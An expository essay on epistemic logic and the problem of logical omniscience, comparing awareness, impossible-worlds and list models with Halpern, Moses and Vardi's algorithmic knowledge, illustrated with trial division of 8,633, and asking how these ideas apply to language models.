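# Algorithmic knowledge: what agents with limited computing power can be said to know, and whether it covers language models

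## The standard model of knowledge and why it credits agents with too much

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge. It treats "the agent knows that" as an operator on statements and asks which inferences with that operator are correct. The philosopher G. H. von Wright raised the idea in the early 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book on it. In the 1980s, computer scientists began using it to reason about networks of machines. An "agent" in this literature is anything to which someone finds it useful to ascribe knowledge, such as a poker player, a robot, a process running on a computer, or even a wire.

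In the standard logic of knowledge, agents know every logical consequence of what they know, which is a well-known defect. Algorithmic knowledge is one attempt to fix it. An agent knows a statement in this sense only if a procedure the agent has returns "Yes" for that statement. Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed this definition in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994) for agents that have to act on what they know. It is now relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they can hold enough information to settle a question and still fail to answer it.

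### Truth in every situation the agent cannot rule out

Under the standard definition, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. The literature calls these situations "possible worlds", and an agent with incomplete information cannot tell which of them is the actual one. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), a textbook of the field, gives the example of someone walking through San Francisco in sunshine with no news from London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every situation she considers possible, so she knows that it is sunny there. It is raining in London in only some of them, so she does not know whether it is raining there. A reliable weather report would help her by ruling out some of these situations.

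A small card game shows how the definition applies to knowledge about other people's knowledge. Two players each draw one card from a deck of three, A, B and C, and the third card stays face down. There are six possible deals. If player 1 holds A, she considers two of them possible, one in which player 2 has B and one in which he has C. She therefore knows that he has B or C, but not which. She also knows that he does not know her card, because this is true in both deals. If he has B, he cannot rule out that she holds C, and if he has C, he cannot rule out that she holds B.

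Fagin and colleagues make the definition precise for agents that act and communicate over time. At each moment, each agent is in a *local state*, which contains all the information it has. A *global state* (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ) combines the local states of all n agents with the state sₑ of the environment, which covers everything else that matters. A *run* r is a complete history, defined as a function from times 0, 1, 2, … to global states. A *system* is the set of all runs that could occur. A *point* (r, m) is a run r together with a time m, and rᵢ(m) is agent i's local state at that point.

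Two points are *indistinguishable* to agent i, written (r, m) ∼ᵢ (r′, m′), when the agent has the same local state at both, that is, when rᵢ(m) = r′ᵢ(m′). One more ingredient settles which basic statements are true at which points, and a system with this addition is an interpreted system I. With the sign ⊨ for "makes true" and Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ", the truth condition is:

(I, r, m) ⊨ Kᵢφ if and only if (I, r′, m′) ⊨ φ for every point (r′, m′) such that (r′, m′) ∼ᵢ (r, m).

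Halpern and colleagues call this *implicit knowledge*, as opposed to *explicit knowledge*, which the agent itself can use. The only thing about the agent that matters is which points share its local state, so its reasoning plays no role.

In a standard example, a sender (agent 1) has to pass a bit to a receiver (agent 2) over a line that may lose any message in either direction. The sender transmits the bit every round until it gets an acknowledgement. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends an acknowledgement every round. Suppose the bit is 1 and it gets through. The receiver is then in a local state that never occurs when the bit is 0, so it knows the bit is 1, written K₂(bit = 1). When an acknowledgement reaches the sender, the sender knows that the receiver knows this, written K₁K₂(bit = 1). The receiver never knows that its acknowledgement arrived, because the sender's silence could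 also mean that the line keeps losing the sender's messages.

### Logical omniscience

Two facts follow from the truth condition, and both have short proofs.

The first is that agents know all logical truths. If φ is a logical truth, it is true at every point of the system, including every point that agent i cannot distinguish from the present one, so Kᵢφ holds.

The second is that knowledge is closed under known implication. Suppose that at some point agent i knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. At every point indistinguishable from this one, both φ and φ ⇒ ψ are true, which makes ψ true there too. So agent i knows ψ:

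(Kᵢφ ∧ Kᵢ(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kᵢψ.

Together, these two facts imply that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, a property called *logical omniscience*. If ψ follows logically from φ, then φ ⇒ ψ is a logical truth, so the agent knows it by the first fact. If the agent also knows φ, then it knows ψ by the second fact. The same argument works for any number of premises, however long the shortest proof of ψ is.

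Agents in the standard model would be omniscient even if indistinguishability were not an equivalence relation. That assumption implies that agents know only truths, know what they know, and know what they do not know. Philosophers have argued for decades about these properties, especially the last, and one can drop any of the three by choosing a different relation between points. But neither of the proofs above used any property of the relation, and Fagin and colleagues conclude that both results follow from the possible-worlds approach itself. To model agents that are not omniscient, one has to change what "knows" means or what counts as a situation.

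Suppose someone truthfully tells an agent that a certain number is 8,633. At every point where the agent has the resulting local state, the number is 8,633. It is also composite (it has a divisor other than 1 and itself) at all of those points, because 8,633 = 89 × 97 and arithmetic is the same at every point. So the agent implicitly knows that the number is composite, though it may never have divided 8,633 by anything. By the same reasoning, it implicitly knows that 89 is a factor. The first proof covers these truths of arithmetic, even if they are not truths of logic in the narrow sense, because it requires only that a statement be true at every point.

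An agent that has heard only that the number has four digits does not know that it is composite, since 7,919 also has four digits and is prime. The definition gives the right result here because the agent lacks information. But it cannot represent the ignorance of an agent that has all the information and has not done the division. Such an agent might well say that, for all it knows, 8,633 is prime. The model contains no situation in which 8,633 is prime, so the remark is false in the model. The model also does not represent how many divisions the agent can do, which algorithmic knowledge takes into account.

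### Knowledge ascribed from outside

People who design distributed systems (collections of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages) have been comfortable with this result. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) describe this notion of knowledge as external, meaning that the designer uses it to reason about the system but a process cannot use it to answer questions. (In that paper, "implicit knowledge" means something else, what the components could deduce if they pooled their information.) An engineer who says that process 2 does not know that process 3 has failed usually means that process 2's local state is compatible with process 3 still working, and is not suggesting that process 2 has thought about it.

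The bit-transmission example shows how external knowledge helps a designer. If the sender stops transmitting before it knows that the receiver knows the bit, the receiver may never get the bit, so the sender should keep sending until K₁K₂(bit = 0) or K₁K₂(bit = 1) holds. The designer works out in advance that this happens exactly when an acknowledgement has arrived, and writes a program that checks for one. Logical omniscience does no harm here because the designer has already made the inference, and the machine only has to run a trivial test. That seems to be the condition for using external knowledge safely, and it is not always met.

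In the muddy children puzzle, which Fagin and colleagues analyse at length, children have to compute what they know in order to answer a question. Suppose two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either knows if their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Each can then reason that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes. So the second time, both say yes. With more muddy children, the reasoning is more deeply nested and the answer comes later. Under the standard model's truth condition for knowledge, every muddy child knows the answer as soon as it follows from what they have seen and heard. But a child who is not particularly bright may fail to work it out, and so will not say yes.

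Halpern and colleagues conclude that, in general, an agent can base its actions only on what it explicitly knows, and that this requires a suitable algorithm and the resources to run it. For example, the agent that has heard "8,633" might be told, "if you know that the number is composite, say so". On the standard definition, the agent meets the condition as soon as it hears the number, but this doesn't help it carry out the instruction.

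For larger numbers, the standard model gives a plainly wrong answer. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella mention adversaries in computer security who cannot factor a large composite number. The widely used RSA encryption scheme relies on this inability. The recipient publishes the product of two large primes and keeps the primes secret. Like the agent with 8,633, an eavesdropper who reads the published number implicitly knows its factors, because they are the same in every situation compatible with her information. Anyone who knows the factors can decrypt the messages, so a logic that credits every eavesdropper with this knowledge cannot explain why the encryption is secure.

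There are similar cases in distributed computing, where the external notion of knowledge worked so well. Halpern and Pucella point to protocols in which optimal behaviour depends on knowledge that no process could compute in polynomial time, if a widely held conjecture is true.

### Polynomial time

Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible". An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed numbers c and k, it finishes within c·nᵏ steps on every input of length n. When the input is a number, n is roughly its number of digits. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers is polynomial. It takes about n² single-digit multiplications, so 16 for four-digit numbers and 40,000 for 200-digit ones. Finding a factor by trying every possible divisor up to the square root is exponential. It takes up to about 10^(n/2) divisions, which is fewer than a hundred for a four-digit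 number such as 8,633 but about 10¹⁰⁰ for a 200-digit number, more than any machine will ever perform. "Time" here means a count of machine instructions, not seconds, as Halpern and colleagues stress. It is also distinct from the time m that numbers the rounds of a run.

The definition concerns how the required computation grows over inputs of every length, so it does not determine whether 8,633 in particular is hard. Closely related questions can also require very different amounts of computation. Since 2002 mathematicians have had a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a number is prime or composite, and in general it shows that a number is composite without finding a factor. Nobody has published a polynomial-time method for finding the factors on an ordinary computer. The standard model treats "the number is composite" and "89 is a factor" alike, since both are true at every point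 the agent cannot rule out. But given a much longer number, an agent with limited resources may be able to establish that it is composite without being able to identify a factor.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Its *weights* are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. In one *forward pass*, the computer uses the weights and the sequence of tokens so far to calculate each vocabulary entry's probability of being the next token.

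A single forward pass yields only these probabilities. To generate text, the surrounding software picks one token according to them, a step called *sampling*, appends it to the sequence, and runs another forward pass on the longer sequence. The choice usually involves chance, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The weights do not change between passes.

A forward pass over a sequence of a given length takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. A model that must answer "Is 8,633 prime?" with a single token has only one pass to work it out. If it first writes out intermediate steps, such as trial divisions, it gets another pass for each token, and later passes can use the results already written. This intermediate text is called the *chain of thought*. Many current models produce it by default, often at great length, before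 they answer.

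## Explicit and implicit knowledge: lists of sentences, awareness and impossible worlds

Someone may know that it is Monday and that the library is closed on Mondays, and still walk to the library. Let p be "it is Monday" and q be "the library is closed". She knows p and "if p then q", so in the standard model she also knows q. This is harmless if "knows" means implicit knowledge, but it looks wrong for explicit knowledge, which she would have to use before setting out. Since the 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of explicit knowledge under which she can fail to know q.

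Four of these definitions do so without mentioning an algorithm that the agent runs. They differ in how much reasoning they still require of her. In comparing them, I use Eφ for "the agent explicitly knows φ" and keep Kφ for implicit knowledge, without a subscript because one agent at one moment is enough. For the same reason, the literature on these definitions usually uses worlds instead of points in a run.

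### Stored sentences, with and without rules

The most direct definition has the modeller list the sentences that the agent knows at each world. Eφ is true at a world if φ is on that world's list. The library visitor's list contains p and "if p then q" but not q. Lists need not be closed under any form of inference, so one may contain "p and q" but not p. A list may also contain both p and ¬p (not p).

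Konolige (1983), in *A Deductive Model of Belief*, gave the list some structure. His agents work like many AI programs of the time, which stored sentences in a database and ran an inference mechanism over them. An agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes whatever the rules can derive from the base set. (Konolige wrote about belief because a stored sentence may be false, but closure raises the same problem for belief and knowledge.) The rules must be sound, meaning that they never lead from truths to a falsehood, but they may be incomplete.

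The library visitor now believes q if her rules include modus ponens, which leads from p and "if p then q" to q. If they don't, and no other rules yield q, she can hold both premises indefinitely without concluding q. An agent with modus ponens could still lack the rule that leads from "if p then q" and ¬q to ¬p. If it found the library open, it would not conclude that it isn't Monday. With a complete set of rules, an agent believes every logical consequence of its base set, so it is logically omniscient again. Konolige's thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984), includes a formal result relating his model to rival possible-worlds models.

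However, the agent believes everything that the rules can derive in any number of steps. Suppose the base set contains p₁ and a million conditionals, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on. An agent with modus ponens believes the last statement in the chain as well as p₂, which takes only one step to derive. Incomplete rules can therefore model someone who lacks a kind of inference, but they are a poor model of someone who runs out of time. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) later replaced the rules with an unspecified computation that has to finish. They showed that, if this computation meets certain constraints, one agent can reason soundly about another's beliefs by using its own mechanism to simulate the other's.

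### Situations that are incomplete or inconsistent

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, defined explicit belief as truth in every situation the agent considers possible, but his situations differ from possible worlds. A possible world makes every basic statement either true or false, while a situation may support a basic statement's truth, its falsity, both or neither. Compound sentences follow the usual pattern. For example, a situation supports "φ or ψ" if it supports φ or supports ψ, and it supports ¬φ if it supports the falsity of φ.

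The agent explicitly believes φ if every situation in a certain set supports φ. It implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every ordinary possible world compatible with at least one of those situations. Implicit beliefs in this sense are whatever follows from the agent's explicit beliefs, so they can be false, unlike implicit knowledge.

"If p then q" is shorthand for "¬p or q". A situation can support both the truth and the falsity of p while supporting neither for q. Such a situation supports p, and it supports "¬p or q" because it supports ¬p, but it does not support q. An agent who allows for this situation can therefore believe p and "if p then q" without believing q. She must still believe the weaker claim "q, or both p and ¬p", because any situation that supports both premises supports either q or both p and ¬p.

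Many other inferences still hold. The agent believes "φ and ψ" exactly when she believes both parts, and if she believes p, she believes "p or r" for every r. She need not believe all logical truths, since a situation with no information about p does not support "p or ¬p". The inferences that hold are those of first-degree entailment, a fragment of relevance logic.

Levesque wanted his logic to be easier to compute with than the standard one, and for an important class of formulas it is. A *literal* is a basic statement or its negation, and a *clause* is a string of literals joined by "or". A formula in *conjunctive normal form* consists of clauses joined by "and". If the agent's stored beliefs and the question have this form, the answer is yes exactly when every clause in the question contains all the literals of some stored clause. A program can check this by comparing each clause in the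 question with each stored clause, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the stored beliefs times the length of the question. In the library case the stored clauses are "p" and "¬p or q", and the question is "q". The question contains neither stored clause in full, so the answer is no. If the question were "¬p or q or r", the answer would be yes, because it contains all of "¬p or q".

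To see why the test is correct, suppose that some clause in the question does not contain all the literals of any stored clause. Then one can pick from every stored clause a literal that the question clause lacks. A situation that supports just the picked literals supports everything stored, but not the question clause. The argument fails for ordinary logical consequence because the picked literals may include both p and ¬p, which no possible world can support together. No polynomial-time test is known for ordinary consequence on such formulas. The speed of the test also depends on the input already being in conjunctive normal form, because converting an arbitrary formula can make it exponentially longer.

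Sedlár and Vigiani report that some critics object to closure under first-degree entailment, but also see it as a simple model of agents who care more about relevance than about consequence. As a model of limited reasoning, it seems to put the limits in the wrong place. The library visitor fails to conclude q only if she allows for a situation in which it both is and is not Monday, whereas a real person would fail because she had not put the two facts together. The visitor also believes "it is Monday or r" for statements r that she has never thought about.

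### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern's proposal of 1988 leaves the worlds alone and adds a filter. Each world comes with a set of sentences that the agent is *aware of*. She explicitly knows a sentence if she implicitly knows it and is aware of it, so that, with Aφ for "the agent is aware of φ",

Eφ if and only if Kφ ∧ Aφ.

The definition allows any set of sentences as the awareness set. Most applications, especially in economics, use a narrower version in which the agent is aware of certain basic statements and of exactly the sentences built from them. In this version, she fails to know something only because she lacks a concept. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, develop a similar idea, in which an agent has to grasp the topic of a sentence. They adapt an example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England knew that England could avoid war with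 France. This is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France". But William had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to say he knew the longer statement.

Implicit knowledge is still closed under implication, so an aware agent draws every consequence that she is aware of:

(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ (Aψ ⇒ Eψ).

With an arbitrary awareness set, the library visitor can miss q, because the modeller can leave q out of the set. The narrower version rules this out, because she explicitly knows "if p then q" and so must be aware of both the whole sentence and its part q. She therefore explicitly knows that the library is closed, and modus ponens still holds in full. The result for 8,633 is even worse. An agent who has been told the number implicitly knows that it is composite. If being asked whether it is composite makes her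 aware of the statement, she explicitly knows the answer without doing any division.

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, argue that the definition attributes too much explicit knowledge even to agents whose only limitation is awareness. In their example, two students in an exam have to say whether angle x in a figure is 30 degrees. The last step of the solution uses three statements: two sides of a triangle are equal, angles opposite equal sides are equal, and the two angles in question add up to 60 degrees. Deriving the third statement requires a theorem about exterior angles. Both students implicitly know all of this, and student a is also aware of all of it. Student b is unaware of the exterior-angle theorem and the 60-degree sum, but she is aware of the statement "angle x is 30 degrees". By the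 formula above, she explicitly knows that statement, even though she cannot derive it in the exam.

To fix this, Kubono and Tojo add a second kind of indistinguishability. Two worlds are *awareness-indistinguishable* for an agent if she is aware of the same basic statements in both and those statements have the same truth values in both. The symbol ≈ stands for this relation, and ∼ stands for the ordinary one, which depends on her information. To know φ explicitly, she must be aware of φ, and φ must be true at every world reachable from the actual one by any chain of ≈ and ∼ steps.

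The model of the exam has three worlds. At the actual world w, all the relevant statements are true. World v differs from w only in that the 60-degree sum is false, and at world u angle x is not 30 degrees. At w, both students' information rules out v and u, so both implicitly know that x is 30 degrees. But student b is unaware of the 60-degree sum, the only statement on which w and v differ, so w ≈ v for her. At v her information does not rule out u, so v ∼ u. She can therefore get from w to u in two steps, which means she does not explicitly know that x is 30 degrees. Student a is aware of the 60-degree sum, so she cannot take the first step and does explicitly know it.

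This blocks the inference that Kubono and Tojo object to, where the agent reaches a conclusion through statements she cannot entertain, but it blocks little else. An agent still explicitly knows every logical truth she is aware of, and every sentence she is aware of that follows logically from something she explicitly knows. Modus ponens holds for her explicit knowledge, so it again follows that the library visitor knows q. If an agent is aware of everything, her explicit and implicit knowledge coincide. The result for student b also depends on including v, a world where an angle sum is wrong. Kubono and Tojo can include it because they treat facts of geometry as statements that may be false at some worlds. If geometry were the same at every world, as arithmetic was for 8,633, they would have to remove v, and student b would explicitly know the answer again.

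Kubono and Tojo do not claim to model limited computation. They mention a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate because there are too many continuations to search, and they set such cases aside.

### Impossible worlds

Like the standard model, an awareness model cannot represent an agent who thinks that 8,633 might be prime. The number is composite at every world, and she fails to know this only because the sentence is missing from her awareness set. Halpern and Pucella say of a similar example that the agent's ignorance does not come from considering the alternative possible.

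Hintikka defended a more literal approach in 1975, and Veikko Rantala developed it in 1982. They let the agent consider possible some worlds that could not exist. The modeller stipulates which sentences are true at an *impossible world*, and these need not obey any laws of logic. The agent knows φ if φ is true at every world she considers possible, including the impossible ones. The library visitor can therefore know p and "if p then q" without knowing q, if she considers possible one impossible world where the first two are true and q is not. Her knowledge need not be closed under any rule of logic, so she can even know "p and q" without knowing p. Levesque's situations can also be inconsistent, but in them the truth of a compound sentence still depends on its parts.

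With 8,633, the agent considers two worlds, one where the number is composite and an impossible one where it is prime. This matches what she would say about herself. But it is hard to say in general which impossible worlds an agent considers. Hintikka suggested Rantala's "urn models", in which the available objects can change as one reads through a sentence, as if someone were tampering with an urn between draws. Halpern and Pucella complain that no existing proposal generates the worlds needed even for the prime-number example.

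They sketch their own method for constructing the set of worlds an agent considers possible. People rarely list these worlds and instead describe them by some condition, which may let in impossible ones. Suppose an agent wants to know which of k numbers are prime. The description allows every combination of "prime" and "composite", which gives 2ᵏ worlds, all with ordinary multiplication. At most one of them is really possible. A filter then removes the worlds that the agent can recognise as impossible by some simple test, which might establish that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. For example, the numbers 7,919 and 8,633 give four worlds. An agent who finds that 89 × 97 = 8,633 can discard the two in which 8,633 is prime, and is left uncertain only about 7,919. A filter with more resources leaves fewer impossible worlds.

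### Which sets of sentences an agent can know

Halpern and Pucella compare lists, awareness and impossible worlds with algorithmic knowledge, in which the agent knows whatever its algorithm answers "Yes" to. In one sense, all four approaches are equally powerful. For any finite set F of sentences, each has a model in which the agent explicitly knows only the sentences in F, whatever the facts of the world. Levesque's logic, which they don't include in the comparison, would fail this test, since an agent who believes p must also believe "p or r".

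The proof constructs each model directly, starting with a single world that has the desired facts. In the list approach, the agent's list is F. For algorithmic knowledge, the agent's algorithm answers "Yes" to members of F and to nothing else. For impossible worlds, the agent considers only one world possible, and it is an impossible world where the sentences stipulated to be true are exactly those in F.

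In the awareness approach, the agent must also know the members of F implicitly, and F may contain contradictions. The model can handle this by having her consider no world possible. Every sentence is then true in all the worlds she considers possible, since there are none in which it could be false, so she implicitly knows everything. If her awareness set is F, she explicitly knows exactly the sentences in F.

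As a result, none of these frameworks has general laws of knowledge. For any proposed law that goes beyond ordinary propositional logic, some choice of F violates it.

An agent who considers no world possible has contradictory information, which is a strange case to base an equivalence on. If she must consider at least one genuinely possible world, the approaches are no longer equivalent. This requirement doesn't affect lists or algorithms, because their definitions of knowledge don't refer to worlds. In an awareness model, it means that everything she explicitly knows is true together at some possible world, so she can't know both p and ¬p. She can still know p and "if p then q" without knowing q, because q can be true at every world she considers possible and still be missing from her awareness set.

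Impossible-worlds models in which the agent considers at least one genuinely possible world have the same restriction and a further one. If she explicitly knows Eq (that she explicitly knows q), she must also explicitly know q, because Eq is true at the genuinely possible world only if q is true at all the worlds she considers. An awareness model allows her to know Eq without knowing q, because awareness sets can differ between worlds. She may be aware of q at the world she considers possible but not at the actual one.

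Adding probabilities makes the difference much larger. They have to sum to 1 over some set of worlds, so the agent must consider at least one. In an awareness model none of these worlds is impossible, so logically equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds and always have the same probability. If arithmetic is also the same at all of them, the false sentence "8,633 is prime" has probability 0. As Halpern and Pucella point out, this is fine if the probabilities are objective, but not if they are meant to be the agent's own estimates.

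With impossible worlds, the agent can give probability 1/3 to a world where 8,633 is prime and 2/3 to one where it is composite. Her estimates can also be incoherent. If she gives some probability to a world where both φ and ¬φ are true, and the rest to ordinary worlds, the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to more than 1. The only remaining constraint is that each sentence has a probability between 0 and 1.

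### Whether such a framework explains anything

A framework that can represent any set of known sentences may seem to explain none of them. It has one model for a library visitor who misses q and another for a visitor who doesn't, so it gives no reason to expect either. The proof strengthens this objection, because the modeller copies F into the model by hand in each construction. Halpern and Pucella accept much of the objection. They agree with Fagin and colleagues that a list only represents knowledge, and say that anyone using one of these approaches must explain where the list, awareness set, algorithm or impossible worlds came from.

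The objection seems right about the general definitions, but it does not apply to the more specific versions. If awareness depends only on vocabulary, the visitor must know q, so anyone who walks to the closed library is a counterexample. Konolige's model makes the same prediction if the visitor's rules include modus ponens. These versions do make predictions about agents, but they tend to attribute too much knowledge to them. In Konolige's model the agent knows even the conclusion of a million-step chain, and in the awareness version the agent knows every consequence in its vocabulary.

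A model of an agent's knowledge can sometimes be useful without specifying how the agent computes what it knows. Halpern and Pucella imagine Alice wondering whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Eve's limits are computational, but Alice doesn't know which algorithm Eve uses and may not care, so specifying one would mean inventing details. Alice can instead use an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message's content at some worlds and not at others, then assign probabilities to the two groups of worlds to reason about the risk.

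A modeller can put "8,633 is composite" on the list of sentences an agent knows and leave off the factors of a 200-digit number. She does so because of the amount of computation each requires, which neither a list nor an awareness set records. Halpern and Pucella's filter on impossible worlds comes closer, since it is in effect an algorithm with limited resources. But putting an algorithm into the definition of knowledge is not enough by itself, because the one in their proof could be a lookup table with F written into it.

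## Algorithmic knowledge: knowing what one's own procedure can compute

In the standard model, an agent's local state is all the information it has. Halpern and colleagues split this state into two parts, written (A, ℓ). A is the *local algorithm*, the procedure the agent uses to work out what it knows. ℓ is the *local data*, which is everything else in the state, such as messages the agent has received or cards it has seen. The algorithm takes a statement φ and the data ℓ as input, and it must always finish and return one of three answers. "Yes" means the agent knows φ, "No" means the agent does not know φ, and "?" means the algorithm could not determine whether the agent knows φ.

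The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of φ, written Xᵢφ, when the answer is "Yes":

(I, r, m) ⊨ Xᵢφ if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes", where (A, ℓ) is agent i's local state at (r, m).

The model keeps the old definition of implicit knowledge, Kᵢφ, alongside algorithmic knowledge, Xᵢφ. Checking whether Kᵢφ holds requires examining every point that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, whereas checking Xᵢφ requires running the agent's program once.

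A correct "No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false. If an agent has heard only that a number has four digits, the right answer is "No" both for "the number is composite" and for "the number is prime". In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella informally describe "No" as a finding that φ is false, but their formal condition for a correct "No" is that the agent does not know φ. The agent lacks algorithmic knowledge of φ whether the answer is "No" or "?", so the difference between these answers matters only for judging how good the algorithm is.

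### What it takes to have an algorithm

Halpern and colleagues argue that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it. Without this requirement, an agent would know φ whenever it could run some algorithm that gives the right answer, and every agent would be omniscient. Any agent could run a program that always returns "Yes" or one that always returns "No", and one of them gives the right answer about φ, because at any given point the agent either implicitly knows φ or does not. But an agent with these two programs doesn't know which one to run.

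They therefore make the algorithm part of the local state. What an agent knows then depends on what its own program returns, not on whether a suitable program exists. The program can differ from one point to another, since the agent may switch methods or learn a new one after receiving a message.

An agent could still be using the program that always returns "Yes". If someone has told it that a number is 8,633, it has algorithmic knowledge that the number is composite, but also that the number is prime. It would get "Yes" for "the number is composite" even if the number were 7,919, which is prime. The definition allows this, so one needs a separate standard for whether an algorithm is any good.

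### Soundness, completeness and belief

A local algorithm A is *sound* for agent i in a system if its definite answers are always correct. At every point where the agent uses A with data ℓ, and for every statement φ:

- if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes", then Kᵢφ holds
- if A(φ, ℓ) = "No", then Kᵢφ does not hold.

The algorithm is *complete* if it never returns "?". Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "?" is sound and one that always returns "Yes" is complete. An algorithm with both properties returns "Yes" exactly when the agent implicitly knows the statement, which makes the agent logically omniscient again. So an agent with limited resources that makes no mistakes must answer "?" to some questions.

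Without soundness, algorithmic knowledge is only a kind of belief, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent's algorithm divides a number by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and declares it prime if all four divisions leave a remainder. The algorithm returns "Yes" for "8,633 is prime", so the agent "knows" something false, since 8,633 is 89 × 97. If the algorithm is sound, Xᵢφ implies Kᵢφ, which implies that φ is true. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella also says the general notion could be called belief, but he keeps the word "knowledge" because the literature uses it.

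A program can be sound by luck. Suppose it returns "Yes" for the sentence "8,633 is composite" and "?" for everything else. The sentence is true at every point, so the program is sound in any system, even if its author was guessing. It seems right to credit someone with this knowledge if she learned the fact by heart, as most people learned that 7 × 8 = 56, but the definition does not distinguish her from someone who guessed. Now suppose the sentence is "the number I was told is composite", and the program returns "Yes" whatever the number is. That answer is wrong for 7,919, which is prime, so the program is not sound. For statements of arithmetic, soundness seems to be a serious requirement only if the program must handle a range of cases.

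An algorithm usually doesn't need to be complete, because a program that acts on what it knows contains only a few tests of knowledge and reaches them only in certain local states. Halpern and colleagues therefore define an algorithm as complete with respect to a set of statements Φ and a set of local data L if it gives a definite answer for every statement in Φ whenever the data are in L.

Designers of distributed systems say things like "once process 1 knows that process 2 has the message, it stops sending", and then write a test for an acknowledgement. Process 1 may have enough information before the acknowledgement comes. For example, it may have heard from process 3, which could not have sent its message unless process 2 had received the original one. In practice, process 1 would usually not check for this and would keep sending. Halpern and colleagues conclude that such designers often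 mean algorithmic knowledge, even though their language suggests implicit knowledge.

Some earlier accounts of explicit knowledge fit into the framework. The clause-by-clause test from Levesque's logic becomes a local algorithm that returns "Yes" if the question passes and "?" otherwise. This algorithm is sound and runs in polynomial time but is not complete. For Konolige's agents, the base set of sentences is the local data and the inference rules determine the algorithm, as long as some program can always decide whether a sentence is derivable. If an agent's algorithm is sound, and the agent counts as aware of the statements for which the algorithm returns "Yes" or "No", then algorithmic knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness.

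Algorithmic knowledge has no general laws of its own, but there are two laws that connect it with implicit knowledge:

Xᵢφ ⇒ KᵢXᵢφ and ¬Xᵢφ ⇒ Kᵢ¬Xᵢφ.

An agent always implicitly knows whether it has algorithmic knowledge of φ. At every point it cannot distinguish from the present one, it has the same local state, and so the same algorithm and data, which produce the same answer. This holds whether or not the algorithm is sound. But the agent need not have algorithmic knowledge of its algorithmic knowledge. A program that handles only arithmetic could return "Yes" for "8,633 is composite" and "?" for "I know that 8,633 is composite".

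### Trial division of 8,633

Suppose the agent with 8,633 has the number in its data and a fixed budget of divisions. Its algorithm tests whether the number is composite by dividing it by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). If a division leaves no remainder, the algorithm returns "Yes". If it reaches a prime whose square is larger than the number, it returns "No", because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. If it runs out of divisions first, it returns "?". The algorithm is sound for any budget.

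With a budget of 10 divisions, the last prime it tries is 29. None of the first ten primes divides 8,633, so the answer is "?". The first prime that does is 89, the 24th prime, so the answer is "Yes" only with a budget of at least 24. In the standard model, the agent knows that the number is composite whatever the budget.

Ten divisions are enough for about 84% of four-digit numbers, because those have a prime factor of 29 or less. With 24 divisions, the algorithm gives a definite answer for every number below 97², which is 9,409. It returns "No" for 7,919 after 23 divisions, because the next prime is 89 and 89² = 7,921, which is greater than 7,919. One more division, by 97, would make the algorithm complete for this question on all four-digit numbers.

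Suppose the algorithm also answers questions of the form "does d divide the number?" by doing the one division required. It returns "Yes" for "89 divides 8,633", so an agent with a budget of 10 has algorithmic knowledge that 89 divides 8,633. The agent has no algorithmic knowledge that 8,633 is composite, although this follows immediately. It only has to check the factor it is given in the first case, but to show that 8,633 is composite it has to find a factor itself. It could answer, as 24 separate questions, whether each of the first 24 primes divides 8,633 and still be unable to answer whether any of them does.

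A program could draw this conclusion after finding out about 89 if it stored each factor it confirmed and checked the stored factors before it started dividing. The agent's local data would then change after the question about 89, and from that point on it would have algorithmic knowledge that the number is composite. But the definition does not require agents to have such a program, and even an agent that has one lacks this knowledge until its data have changed.

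The definition also doesn't limit how many steps the algorithm may take, whereas the logic in *Knowledge on a Budget* (2026), for example, attaches resource requirements to evidence. It does assume that the answer arrives within one round, so a longer calculation must span several local states. If an agent can do ten divisions per round and records its progress in its local data, it answers "?" in the first two rounds and "Yes" in the third. Halpern and colleagues point out that the "step logics" of Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, in which an agent draws a limited number of inferences at each moment, are a special case. In these logics, the local data are the sentences deduced so far, and the algorithm only looks up whether a sentence is among them.

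### Better data and better algorithms

Splitting the local state separates two reasons why one agent knows more than another. Halpern and colleagues compare this with the difference between knowing that something is the case, which depends on the data, and knowing how to do something, which depends on the algorithm. Their example is blackjack, where players draw cards one at a time and lose if their total goes over 21. A naive player looks only at her own hand and the cards on the table, and follows a simple rule. A sophisticated player also remembers the cards from earlier rounds and has a better method for deciding whether to draw. The odds are against the naive player but favour a sufficiently good card counter.

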